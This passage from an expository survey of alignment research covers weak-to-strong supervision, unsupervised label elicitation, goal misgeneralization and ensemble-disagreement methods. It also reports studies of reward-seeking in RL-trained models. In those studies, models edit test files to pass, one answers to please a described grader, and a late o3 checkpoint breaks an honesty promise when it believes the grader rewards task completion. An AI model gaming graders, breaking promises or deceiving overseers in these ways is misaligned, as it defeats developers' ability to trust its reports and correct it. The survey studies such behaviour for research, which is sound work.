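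The larger models, or students, did copy some of their supervisors' mistakes. In many cases, a student agreed with its supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, which is possible only if the student reproduced some of the supervisor's errors. When the student was much more capable than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned those errors. But larger students copied fewer of the mistakes than smaller ones.

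The researchers then changed how easy the mistakes were to predict. When they replaced a weak model's errors with the same number of random ones, a simple classifier became much more accurate than its labels. In the opposite test, they wrote the weak model's answer into every prompt, so that the student could repeat it. The share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%. Adding a training objective that rewards a student for trusting its own confident answers had recovered about 80% on the original tasks, but only about 5% with the weak model's answer in the prompt.

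This agrees with the earlier calculation in bits, where labelling errors favoured a model of the labeller only if that model could predict them. The OpenAI team warned that their main results might be too optimistic because language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and so may predict people's mistakes more easily than a small model's.

### Labels without a labeller

One response is to do without the labeller. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a pretrained model generate its own labels. Their algorithm starts with a few random labels, then adds and revises labels to increase

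α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions.

The first term is high when the model can predict each label from the rest, which suggests that the labels express a single concept. The second penalizes contradictions such as calling two different answers to the same problem correct. Without this penalty, the algorithm could give every example the same label, which makes each label easy to predict. The table shows the accuracy of models fine-tuned on the resulting labels:

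| Task | Model's own labels | Correct labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Judging answers to questions that invite common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post | 79.7% | 80.5% | not reported |

On the blog task, people were right only about 60% of the time, and prompting the model with their labels didn't bring out its full ability. When the model had no human labels to fit, it couldn't copy the labellers' errors.

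The method found the intended concept in these tasks, but Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which it should fail. They defined the better poem in each pair as the one that mentioned the sun. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and the method did no better than guessing. The method can bring out a concept only if the model already connects that concept with the task.

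### Salience and simplicity

Many of these researchers explain their results by salience, or how prominent a feature is to the model. Canavan and colleagues suggest that political leaning is more salient than factual accuracy, but they infer this from the answers the methods gave. Salience can explain those answers only if someone measures it independently of them. In 2023, the OpenAI team listed finding a good definition of salience as an open problem.

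One candidate measure of a feature's simplicity is how much of the variation in a model's activations it accounts for. Poulis and colleagues compared a direction that tracks truth in all their statements with one that reverses on negated statements. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. By the middle layers, the general direction accounted for more. This shift matches the change in how the probes handled negation, and the measure doesn't depend on a probe's success on the harder tasks. But a rule with a very short description might have only a small effect on the activations, so variance and simplicity can differ.

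Wen and colleagues' score is closer to description length, because labels that are predictable from one another take few bits to encode. This resembles prequential coding, except that the model predicts each label from all the others instead of only the earlier ones. By this measure, a salient concept is one that is simple relative to the pretrained model, which serves as the description language.

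The language that determines which rules are simple for a model can differ greatly from Python, where `"sun" in poem` is about as short as a rule can be. A pretrained model judging poems has no reason to connect quality with the sun, so the rule isn't simple for it. Goodman's speakers of green and grue disagreed about simplicity for a similar reason.

Further training can also change how a model represents truth. The OpenAI team found that fine-tuning a model on weak labels made the correct answers easier to read from its activations. Probes trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy before fine-tuning and 78% after. Ying and colleagues found that training a base model into a chat model separates its representation of sycophantic lying from its representations of other kinds of truth. A probe that detects such lies in the base model may therefore miss them in the chat model.

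Researchers could use salience to predict which feature an unsupervised method will find if they measured the complexity of each feature separately, as Marty and colleagues did for colour and shape. For the probe trained on number comparisons, they would instead need to measure how much the direction it learns overlaps with the model's representation of endorsement, because endorsement never competes with truth in that probe's training data.

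## Coding for a grader, to do the task or to please the scorer

Language models learn much of their programming skill through reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, often by running tests on the program, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If the grader gives high scores only to programs that do what the user wants, the rules "do what the user wants" and "do what the grader rewards" both earn full marks. The second rule corresponds to the human simulator in the SmartVault problem, with a grader in place of the person. The hard cases are those where the grader is mistaken or absent.

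A model that follows the second rule is called a reward-seeker. Its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating, for example by editing the tests. A model can cheat out of a narrow habit, such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without any beliefs about graders.

A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals reward-seeking. Researchers asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained stray metadata describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should output an even number and answered 4. But a model can also act on beliefs about its grader without writing them down, so researchers need a way to test its behaviour.

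### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, designed such a test in a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They start with a choice that has no right answer, such as whether a Python program builds a list with a one-line "comprehension" or a longer "for-loop". Then they take these steps:

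1. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and textbooks, set in a world where the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops.
2. The team fine-tunes one copy of the model under test on these documents.
3. They fine-tune a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Both copies write programs, and the team counts how many use comprehensions.

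The documents describe only what each party wants. They never show an AI system acting on those wishes, because the model might just imitate that system.

The grader gap is the difference between the two copies:

gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users prefer loops) − (rate when the grader prefers loops and users prefer comprehensions).

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap is +30 percentage points, toward the grader's preference. A negative gap would mean that the model follows the users' preference.

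A style that is very common or very rare has little room to change, so Højmark and colleagues mostly compare log-odds. In the example, the odds of a comprehension are 70/30 = 2.33 in the first copy and 40/60 = 0.67 in the second. Their ratio is 3.5, so the log-odds differ by 1.25. Rates of 98% and 95% differ by only three points, but their odds differ by a factor of 2.6.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be easier, but a model may disbelieve the claim or recognize it as a test. One model reasoned that it should choose the users' style because graders would reward that style.

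### Why one belief isn't enough

Teaching the model only about the grader would leave the result ambiguous. A model that wants to serve users might infer that users like whatever the grader likes. The table uses invented rates to show how a reward-seeker and a model that serves users might then behave:

| What the documents describe | Reward-seeker uses comprehensions | Model that serves users does |
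|---|---|---|
| Grader prefers comprehensions | 70% | 70% |
| Grader prefers loops | 40% | 40% |
| Grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops | 70% | 40% |
| Grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions | 40% | 70% |

The first two rows can't separate the two models. In the last two, the gap is +30 points for one and −30 for the other.

Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem in early experiments. They had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that European law required comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must endorse the law and started writing comprehensions. In a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they add that documents praising comprehensions might also just make comprehensions more salient to the model.

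### Four checkpoints of o3

The team applied the test to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one RL run of o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They compared four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional European law that they expected the model to care about least. Each checkpoint required 36 fine-tuned models, to cover six pairs of parties, three choices of coding style and two directions.

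Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party it was compared with. Gaps between pairs without the grader changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints had simply become more responsive to everything in the documents. But of the four sets the team examined most closely, only two showed a clear rise, and the other two gave mixed results.

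Coding style is harmless, so the team also tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but it can't complete the task without that tool. In one version of the documents, the grader rewards completing tasks at any cost while the leadership demands honesty. In the other, the roles are reversed. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

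| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The grader's supposed preference multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by 68 at the late one. One transcript from the late checkpoint contains reasoning that the leadership treated any deception as a serious failure and that the grader would run the tests. The model then made the promise and broke it. Results were similar on a second task, which put the model under pressure to falsify regulatory reports.

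The 9% figure shows that the late checkpoint was usually honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who saw only that behaviour could not tell it from a commitment to honesty, but this honesty would give little protection where the model expected a different grader or no grader.

### Models with a known target

Nobody knows in advance whom a real model is trying to please, so Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, users or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the test identified the correct target for all three. For example, the version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 points. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The original model already favoured the grader, and the extra training shifted it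 towards users without fully reversing that preference.

The team also tested two reward hackers from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Redwood had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 with RL on coding tasks until they learned to edit the test files. For the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in its reward-hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. Redwood had independently noted that gpt-oss-120b seemed to absorb the training more strongly.

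Højmark and colleagues treat these figures both as a check on the test and as evidence that training on reward hacking increases reward-seeking. The figures can't fully support both claims. A larger gap proves that the test works only if we already know that the hackers are reward-seekers, so while the test is in doubt, the same gap can't also prove that they are. The three models with a chosen target are a cleaner check, although the team warns that the models' short fine-tuning may have produced only superficial preferences.

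### One run and a failed replication

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during RL comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The team considered other causes of the trend, such as later checkpoints learning more from the documents or reasoning for longer, and found that none explained it. The test also compares the grader's influence only with that of another named party, so some unnamed target might have more influence than either.

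In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) made a first attempt to replicate the effect in another model, applying the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL. The effect did not replicate. Olmo may not have become a reward-seeker, which would mean the o3 result depends on the model or its training. But Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the test worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model could reflect a poor setup.

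### How selection changes a trait

Most theories of why RL would produce a reward-seeker start from selection. According to Mallen and Shlegeris's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), training favours a pattern of thought to the extent that it leads to behaviour that gets the pattern selected.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, express this with an equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be 1 for answers that show some trait and 0 for the rest, and let ω be the factor by which an update changes an answer's probability. The share of answers with the trait then changes by

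ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

the covariance of the two. Suppose that 10% of answers show the trait, and an update multiplies their probability by 1.09 and that of all other answers by 0.99. The covariance is 0.1 × 1.09 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.009, so the share rises from 10% to 10.9%. The reward need not mention the trait, which only has to occur more often in the answers that training reinforces.

Soubki and colleagues showed this with a small model that answered arithmetic questions with four options. Each training prompt included a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. When at least half of the suggestions were right, the model learned to follow them, and in the test it followed almost every wrong one. A suggestion that is right half the time is right twice as often as a random guess, so following suggestions earned reward even though nobody had asked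 the model to do so.

The equation is an identity that holds for any change in the probabilities. It measures how selection affects a trait, but it doesn't predict which traits will be correlated with reward.

### A strategy that transfers

*Physics of RL* (2026) offers such a prediction in a toy model, where the important factor is how varied the training is. On each type of task, or environment, the model either reasons about how to get reward, with probability p, or relies on habits suited to that environment. Its expected reward is

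R = p × s + (1 − p) × l,

where s is the average reward when it reasons about reward and l is the average reward from its local habits. Training can raise p, s and l. Improvements can also transfer, so that practice in one environment changes behaviour in others.

If training follows the gradient of R, the log-odds of p rise at a rate of p(1 − p)(s − l), and the log-odds of l rise at a rate of (1 − p)l(1 − l). Now suppose there are N identical environments. If the tendency to reason about reward transfers fully among them, each environment raises p in all the others, so the first rate is multiplied by N. If local habits don't transfer at all, the second rate stays the same.

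For a numerical run, let reasoning about reward always earn full marks (s = 1), let local habits start at l = 0.2, and let p start at 0.001. With one environment, the log-odds of p initially rise at about 0.0008 and those of l at 0.16, which is 200 times as fast. The local habits become good before the model has reasoned about reward often enough to reinforce it. With 200 environments, the two rates start out equal. If training stops when the average reward reaches 0.99, the equations give these results:

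| Environments | Final probability of reasoning about reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 7% |
| 110 | 55% |
| 200 | 98% |

The switch is abrupt because the more often the model seeks reward, the more often training can reward it for doing so. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes similar "rich-get-richer" dynamics in a model of how the starting point affects RL.

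A lower starting probability requires a greater variety of environments. For p to reach one half in this example, training needs about 11 environments if p starts at 1%, 109 if it starts at 0.1%, and 1,080 if it starts at 0.01%. In the simulations in *Physics of RL*, plotting the number needed against the starting probability on logarithmic scales also gives a nearly straight line. The pattern held when the environments differed, as long as reward-seeking had an average advantage in skill and transferred at least as well as local habits.

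The result depends heavily on these conditions. The toy model assumes that getting better at a task by habit doesn't help a model that reasons about reward, that transfers add up, and that every attempt either is or isn't reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* calls several of its assumptions unrealistic and proposes testing them on language models in which researchers can measure or set the skills and transfers. The o3 results don't provide that test, because they compare different amounts of training, not different numbers of environments.

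Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), written with colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, goes further with a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team verified the framework across different RL pipelines and models. Such measurements could help test the toy model's prediction that more varied training favours reward-seeking. In the toy model, this happens even when the total amount of training stays the same, because dividing it among more environments slows the learning of habits specific to each one, while every environment still contributes to learning a shared strategy.

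### Reinforcement and description length

Description length can also favour reward-seeking over local habits. If a general strategy of finding out what the grader rewards takes 5,000 bits, and each environment otherwise needs its own 200-bit habit, the general strategy is shorter once there are more than 25 environments. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives two reasons why training might favour a single goal that applies everywhere: it gets reinforced in more circumstances, and it is simple in the Occam's razor sense.

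The two explanations make different predictions when a short rule is rarely tried or doesn't transfer. A rule can have a short description even if the model never tries it during training, but training can't reinforce it unless the model tries it. And if learning to reason about the grader in one environment had no effect in the others, adding environments would give reward-seeking no advantage in the toy model, even though reward-seeking would still have a shorter description than a long list of habits.

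Neither argument explains why a model would learn to please the grader instead of doing what the user wants, since doing what the user wants is also a general rule. A reader of *Physics of RL* made a similar point about arithmetic, which is useful in many environments but isn't a form of reward-seeking. If both rules earn the same reward everywhere, selection doesn't change the odds between them, just as easy examples don't under Bayes' rule.

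Mistakes by the grader can shift those odds. Suppose that 1% of a model's attempts follow the grader and the rest follow the user, that the grader is wrong on 2% of tasks, and that each round of training changes the shares in proportion to reward. Following the grader earns 1 on average and following the user earns 0.98, so each round multiplies the odds of following the grader by 1/0.98. After about 230 rounds, half of the attempts follow the grader. If developers then corrected every mistake in the grader, the two rules would earn equal rewards again, so training would stop favouring reward-seeking, but the rewards would not reverse the shift.

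## Training several models to disagree on the hard cases

Reinforcement learning can teach the wrong rule even when the grader makes no mistakes. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They rewarded the agent only for collecting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the randomly generated training levels. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

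"Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earn the same reward on every training level, and the agent learned to go to the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its skills in the new setting but pursues a different goal. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Such counterexamples don't have to resemble the hard cases closely. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it wherever it was placed.

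Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more. Their mazes contained goals in three colours and four shapes, and they tested 108 agents on pairs of objects. Crosses had the strongest influence and black had the weakest. So we can't rank "colour" and "shape" by simplicity without knowing the specific colours, shapes and network.

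Brown and Young also built a small mathematical model to predict these preferences. In its simplest form, each feature i has a salience sᵢ. After training on one goal, an object that shares only feature i with the goal gets a fraction

sᵢ² / (s_shape² + s_colour²)

of the goal's value. If the shape has a salience of 2 and the colour 1, an object with the right shape gets 80% and one with the right colour gets 20%. The full model, fitted only to agents trained on one goal, also predicted the preferences of agents trained on two goals in succession. Those agents still valued features of their first goal after the second stage of training. The evidence comes from one type of network in one kind of maze, with a single random seed per agent.

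Each trained agent shows only one of the rules that fit its training data. Researchers can instead train several models that all fit the easy cases but give different answers on the hard ones, and then choose among them.

### Different seeds, same shortcut

Training the same network from different random starting weights is the obvious way to get several models, but it can produce models that behave alike. Langosco and colleagues tried ten seeds, and the agents' behaviour was consistent across all of them. In *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) trained 100 networks on pictures in which colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label equally well, and all 100 relied mainly on colour. On photographs of faces, where ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the label, all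 100 relied mainly on ethnicity.

Training with a new seed draws another rule from the same distribution. If one run in a hundred learns the intended rule, ten runs have about a 90% chance of all missing it, and trainers need 299 runs for a 95% chance of finding it at least once. New seeds are more useful when a network doesn't strongly favor one rule, as with the transformers that learned a word-order rule in some runs and a sentence-structure rule in others.

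Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, compared this approach with their own method, DivDis, on photographs of birds. In training, every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. The test included the other combinations, and the table shows accuracy on whichever combination each method handled worst:

| Method, with two models or heads | Worst-group accuracy |
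|---|---|
| Average of two networks with different seeds | 34.8% |
| Better of two such networks, chosen using labels | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

Choosing the better network hardly helped, which is what we would expect if both had learned to look at the background.

### Two heads and four pictures

DivDis uses labelled training data and a set of unlabelled "target" inputs, which here are the hard cases. One shared network turns each input into a list of features. Several small final parts, called heads, each use these features to give an answer. Training minimises

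label loss on the training data + λ₁ × mutual information + λ₂ × label-proportion penalty.

The first term trains every head to fit the easy cases. The other two, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂, depend only on the heads' predictions on the target inputs.

Mutual information measures how well we can predict one head's answer from another's. For two heads, it is

I = Σ P(a, b) log₂ [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ],

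where P(a, b) is the share of target inputs on which the first head answers a and the second answers b. It is zero if the answers are statistically independent.

Suppose that the training data show cows on grass and camels on sand, an example that Lee and colleagues use. The target set has four pictures: a cow on grass, a camel on sand, a cow on sand and a camel on grass. The first head goes by the animal, so its answers are cow, camel, cow, camel. The table gives the penalties for five possible second heads, assuming that we expect half of the target pictures to show cows:

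| Second head's answers | Mutual information | Label-proportion penalty |
|---|---|---|
| cow, camel, cow, camel (same as the first) | 1 bit | 0 |
| cow, camel, camel, cow (goes by background) | 0 | 0 |
| camel, cow, camel, cow (reverses the first) | 1 bit | 0 |
| cow, cow, cow, cow | 0 | 1 bit |
| cow, camel, cow, cow | 0.31 bits | 0.19 bits |

When the two heads are identical, "cow, cow" and "camel, camel" each occur half the time. Independent answers would produce each of these pairs a quarter of the time, so the mutual information is 2 × ½ × log₂ 2 = 1 bit. When the second head classifies by background, all four pairs of answers occur equally often, and the mutual information is zero.

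A head that reverses every answer also gets a penalty of 1 bit, because it still relies on the animal. This is why Lee and colleagues chose mutual information over a simple reward for disagreement. A head that always answers "cow" has no mutual information with the other, but the label-proportion term penalises it because only half the answers are expected to be "cow". This term assumes that trainers roughly know the mix of answers on the hard cases. If the correct answer to almost all of them is "no", a wrong guess about the mix could lead the term to penalise the intended rule, although Lee and colleagues found that their results weren't very sensitive to this setting.

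In the second stage, trainers choose a head by ranking the target inputs by how much the heads' predictions differ, labelling the top few, and keeping the head that is most accurate on them. A label for the cow on sand is enough to choose between a head that uses the animal and one that uses the background. In some of the bird and face experiments, DivDis with four labels beat two fine-tuning methods that used 128. Labelling random inputs is less efficient. If the heads differ on 10% of the target set, trainers need 29 random labels for a 95% chance of including at least one input on which the heads differ.

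### How often the rules should differ

The animal and background rules give independent answers on these four pictures because they disagree on half of them. If they disagreed on only 10% of the target pictures, the two correct rules would have a mutual information of 0.53 bits, and the penalty would push the heads to differ on pictures where both rules give the same answer.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a method called D-BAT that makes a stronger assumption. They train one model normally, then train a second to fit the same labels with an added penalty on each unlabelled input:

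−log [ p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0) ],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities for each answer. The penalty is lowest when the models confidently give opposite answers. On the four pictures, it therefore penalises the background rule for correctly calling the cow on grass a cow.

D-BAT still worked well in several tests. When colour and shape both identified handwritten digits, ordinary training gave 12.3% accuracy on randomly coloured digits, while the better of two D-BAT models reached 90.2%. The choice of unlabelled data mattered more on images that joined a digit to a photograph of a car or truck. Accuracy on the photographs rose from 50% to 73.3% when the unlabelled images also showed cars and trucks, but only to 58.0% when they showed other things, such as frogs and cats.

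*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) defines the mix rate as the share of target inputs on which the rules differ. The user gives the paper's algorithm, ACE, a lower bound on this rate. ACE then trains the heads to disagree more confidently on the inputs where they already disagree most, up to that share of inputs, and does not train them to disagree on the rest. With a bound of 50%, the animal and background heads would have to differ only on the cow on sand and the camel on grass.

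Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six image and text datasets while varying the mix rate from 10% to 100%:

| Method | What it encourages on the target data | Mix rate where it worked best |
|---|---|---|
| DivDis | independent answers | 50% |
| D-BAT | opposite answers | 100% |
| ACE | disagreement on a chosen minimum share of inputs | at or somewhat above the chosen minimum |

ACE did poorly when the true rate was below its bound. Daniels and colleagues suggest trying several bounds and keeping the highest one that doesn't make the loss on held-out data much worse. They set the cutoff for "much worse" using the true answers, which trainers wouldn't have for real hard cases. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* also found that DivDis and D-BAT are highly sensitive to the distribution of the unlabelled data.

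### Trivial differences

Two heads can satisfy a penalty without learning different, useful rules. A head that gives each of the four pictures a 50% chance of showing a cow gets no penalty from either DivDis term for target data. Daniels and colleagues note that DivDis does not discourage such uncertain predictions, whereas ACE trains its heads to make confident ones.

With D-BAT, the second model may learn to tell the unlabelled inputs from the training ones, perhaps because a different camera took them. It can then copy the first model's predictions on training-like inputs and reverse them on the others. This rule resembles quus, except that it changes with the camera instead of at the number 57. Pagliardini and colleagues say their method fails this way whenever telling the two datasets apart is easier than learning a new feature. Daniels and colleagues similarly warn that ACE's heads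 may disagree because of features irrelevant to the task.

Other methods compare what the models are sensitive to rather than their answers. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) use each model's input gradient, which lists how much the output changes when each part of the input changes slightly. They penalise the squared cosine of the angle between two models' gradients, which is zero when the gradients are at right angles.

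This alone doesn't prevent trivial differences. Suppose an input has three numbers and the third is always zero in natural data. The models x₁ + x₃ and x₁ − x₃ have gradients (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1), which are at right angles, but they give the same output on every natural input. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad therefore add a second penalty for sensitivity to changes that don't occur in natural data, which in this example removes x₃ from both models. They use unlabelled examples to learn which changes are natural, so this method also depends on having suitable data.

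### When no head learns the intended rule

Lee and colleagues tested whether their method could find four rules at once. Each image combined a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph, and any one of them predicted the label. They compared DivDis with an earlier method by Teney and others, called Evading, which trains separate models with different gradients. The table shows the best accuracy of any head or model when only one part of the image was informative, where guessing gives 50%:

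| Method | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis, 2 heads | 98.1% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |
| Evading, 16 models | 96.6% | 72.1% | 64.6% | 58.4% |
| Upper bound | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

Even the best of the four heads is barely better than guessing at classifying by the photograph, so if that were the intended rule, more labels wouldn't help find a good head. The researchers knew this test had four features, but trainers who don't know how many rules fit their data can't tell whether they have enough heads. The models in Evading learned more of the photograph rule, but on larger images they learned only the digit.

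Scimeca and colleagues also found that forcing networks to disagree can reduce their accuracy. With a penalty adapted from DivDis, 91 of their 100 networks still relied mainly on colour and only 3 on shape. A different penalty raised the number using shape to 12, but average accuracy on pictures like the training ones fell from 100% to 58%, so many of these networks no longer fitted the easy cases. Scimeca and colleagues got broadly similar results without collecting target data, by using an image generator trained on the same pictures. The generator produced new combinations of colour and shape, even though the two always matched in its training data.

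For text, *UNMASK* (2026) takes a more direct approach. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that might serve as shortcuts. It describes each pattern in words and writes a short program that checks for it. People can then judge whether a pattern should matter before anyone labels a hard case. But such a list can contain only rules that the language model can put into words, and it leaves out the intended rule if that rule isn't a surface pattern.

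### Disagreement as a warning

Disagreement between models might also reveal when the easy data don't determine an answer. Pagliardini and colleagues tested this by training ensembles on five kinds of object and then showing them unfamiliar ones. Ordinary ensembles often gave one answer a probability above 90%, while D-BAT ensembles mostly stayed below 70%. On familiar objects, the D-BAT ensembles were 91.2% accurate, compared with 92% for the ordinary ones. However, the D-BAT ensembles had also trained on unlabelled pictures of five other kinds of object, so they had some preparation for unfamiliar ones.

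In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024), Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues removed the need for separate unlabelled data and scaled the approach up to ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. They encouraged models to disagree on the training images that were hardest for the ensemble. To save computation, they compared one random pair of models at a time and changed only the last two layers of each. Averaging 50 such models gave 50.6% accuracy on a difficult set of photographs, compared with 37.9% for a single model.

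Disagreement between the models gave mixed results as a warning. Five models gave an average of 4.68 different answers on one collection of photographs of subjects absent from ImageNet and 4.11 on another, compared with 1.36 on ordinary photographs. But in the ensemble that was best at detecting corrupted versions of familiar photographs, all five models gave different answers even on ordinary ones, so at most one of them could be right. Rubinstein and colleagues could still detect some of the corruption with a score that accounts for the models' confidence. The score was 3.98 on ordinary photographs and 4.16 on slightly corrupted ones.

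Whether models disagree depends on both the data and which models we train. An ensemble of all 65,536 rules that fit the easy five-bit strings would split evenly on every hard string, so it would flag them all without helping to label any. An ensemble of models that share a shortcut would flag none. Useful disagreement requires a small set of plausible rules, and choosing that set again depends on a prior. Pagliardini and colleagues say they aim to find the best of the few simplest hypotheses, which may not be the simplest one.

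Daniels and colleagues applied the idea to small language models in a task that resembles the SmartVault. Each example has several measurements of whether an outcome was good. In the training data the measurements are always right, but in the hard cases someone may have tampered with them. A model could therefore fit the training data by predicting either whether the outcome is good or whether all the measurements are positive.

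In this benchmark, nobody tampers when the outcome really is good, so whenever these rules disagree, the outcome is bad. Trainers can therefore pick the head that answers "no" in those cases without labelling any of them. On the "Diamond in a Vault" dataset, ACE came within one percentage point of the best method, which looks for signs of tampering in the individual measurements. On a dataset of stories, ACE came second to the same method and did much better than the other baselines. ACE used no measurements from the hard cases. The approach works only if trainers know in advance which way the unwanted rule errs.

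### Who supplies the deciding labels

In most problems, someone still has to label a case on which the heads differ. A single model's uncertainty is a poor guide to which case to label. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains that a model that has learned a shortcut can be highly confident where it is wrong. Trainers who label only the inputs it is uncertain about never label those cases. Comparing heads avoids this problem, because two heads can both be confident and still disagree.

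The label is easy to supply in CoinRun. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, let an agent explore 50 levels with the coin in random places and no reward, then used an early version of ACE to find two candidate goals. They could show a person one typical high-scoring image for each goal and ask which was right. The table shows how often different agents got the coin in new levels:

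| Agent | Levels where it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Maximises the average of both candidate goals | 65.42% |
| Pursues the goal that a person chose | 71.70% |

People can recognise a coin wherever it is, but they can't always judge hard cases. One response is to ask them to label the easiest case on which the heads differ. Suppose three heads have each learned one of the rules from the five-bit table. One has learned the intended rule, one has learned "exactly one bit is on", and one has learned to model the labeller, who loses count after two and says "odd". The heads never all agree on a hard string. Strings with three ones are the easiest hard cases, and anyone can count the ones correctly with a little more care. One correct label for such a string eliminates "exactly one bit is on".

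The other two heads differ only on strings with four ones, where the labeller is always wrong. The original labeller's answers on those strings would select the head that models the labeller, so trainers need a better source of labels, such as a second person with more time or better tools.

Without one, the system can abstain whenever the two remaining heads disagree. It then gets the eleven strings with three or five ones right and gives no answer on the five strings with four ones. This works because one of the heads has learned the intended rule. If the two heads had instead learned "exactly one bit is on" and `sum(x)in(1,4)`, they would agree on the same eleven strings and get them all wrong.

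Abstaining also makes a system less useful if it was built to handle the hard cases. An agent that has to act can sometimes serve several possible goals at once, as the CoinRun agent did when it maximised the average of two. This worked because collecting the coin doesn't prevent the agent from reaching the end of the level. When the candidate goals conflict, an action can have a high average score but a very low score on the intended goal. A more cautious agent would take only actions that were acceptable under every candidate goal, but this gives no protection if the intended goal isn't among the candidates.
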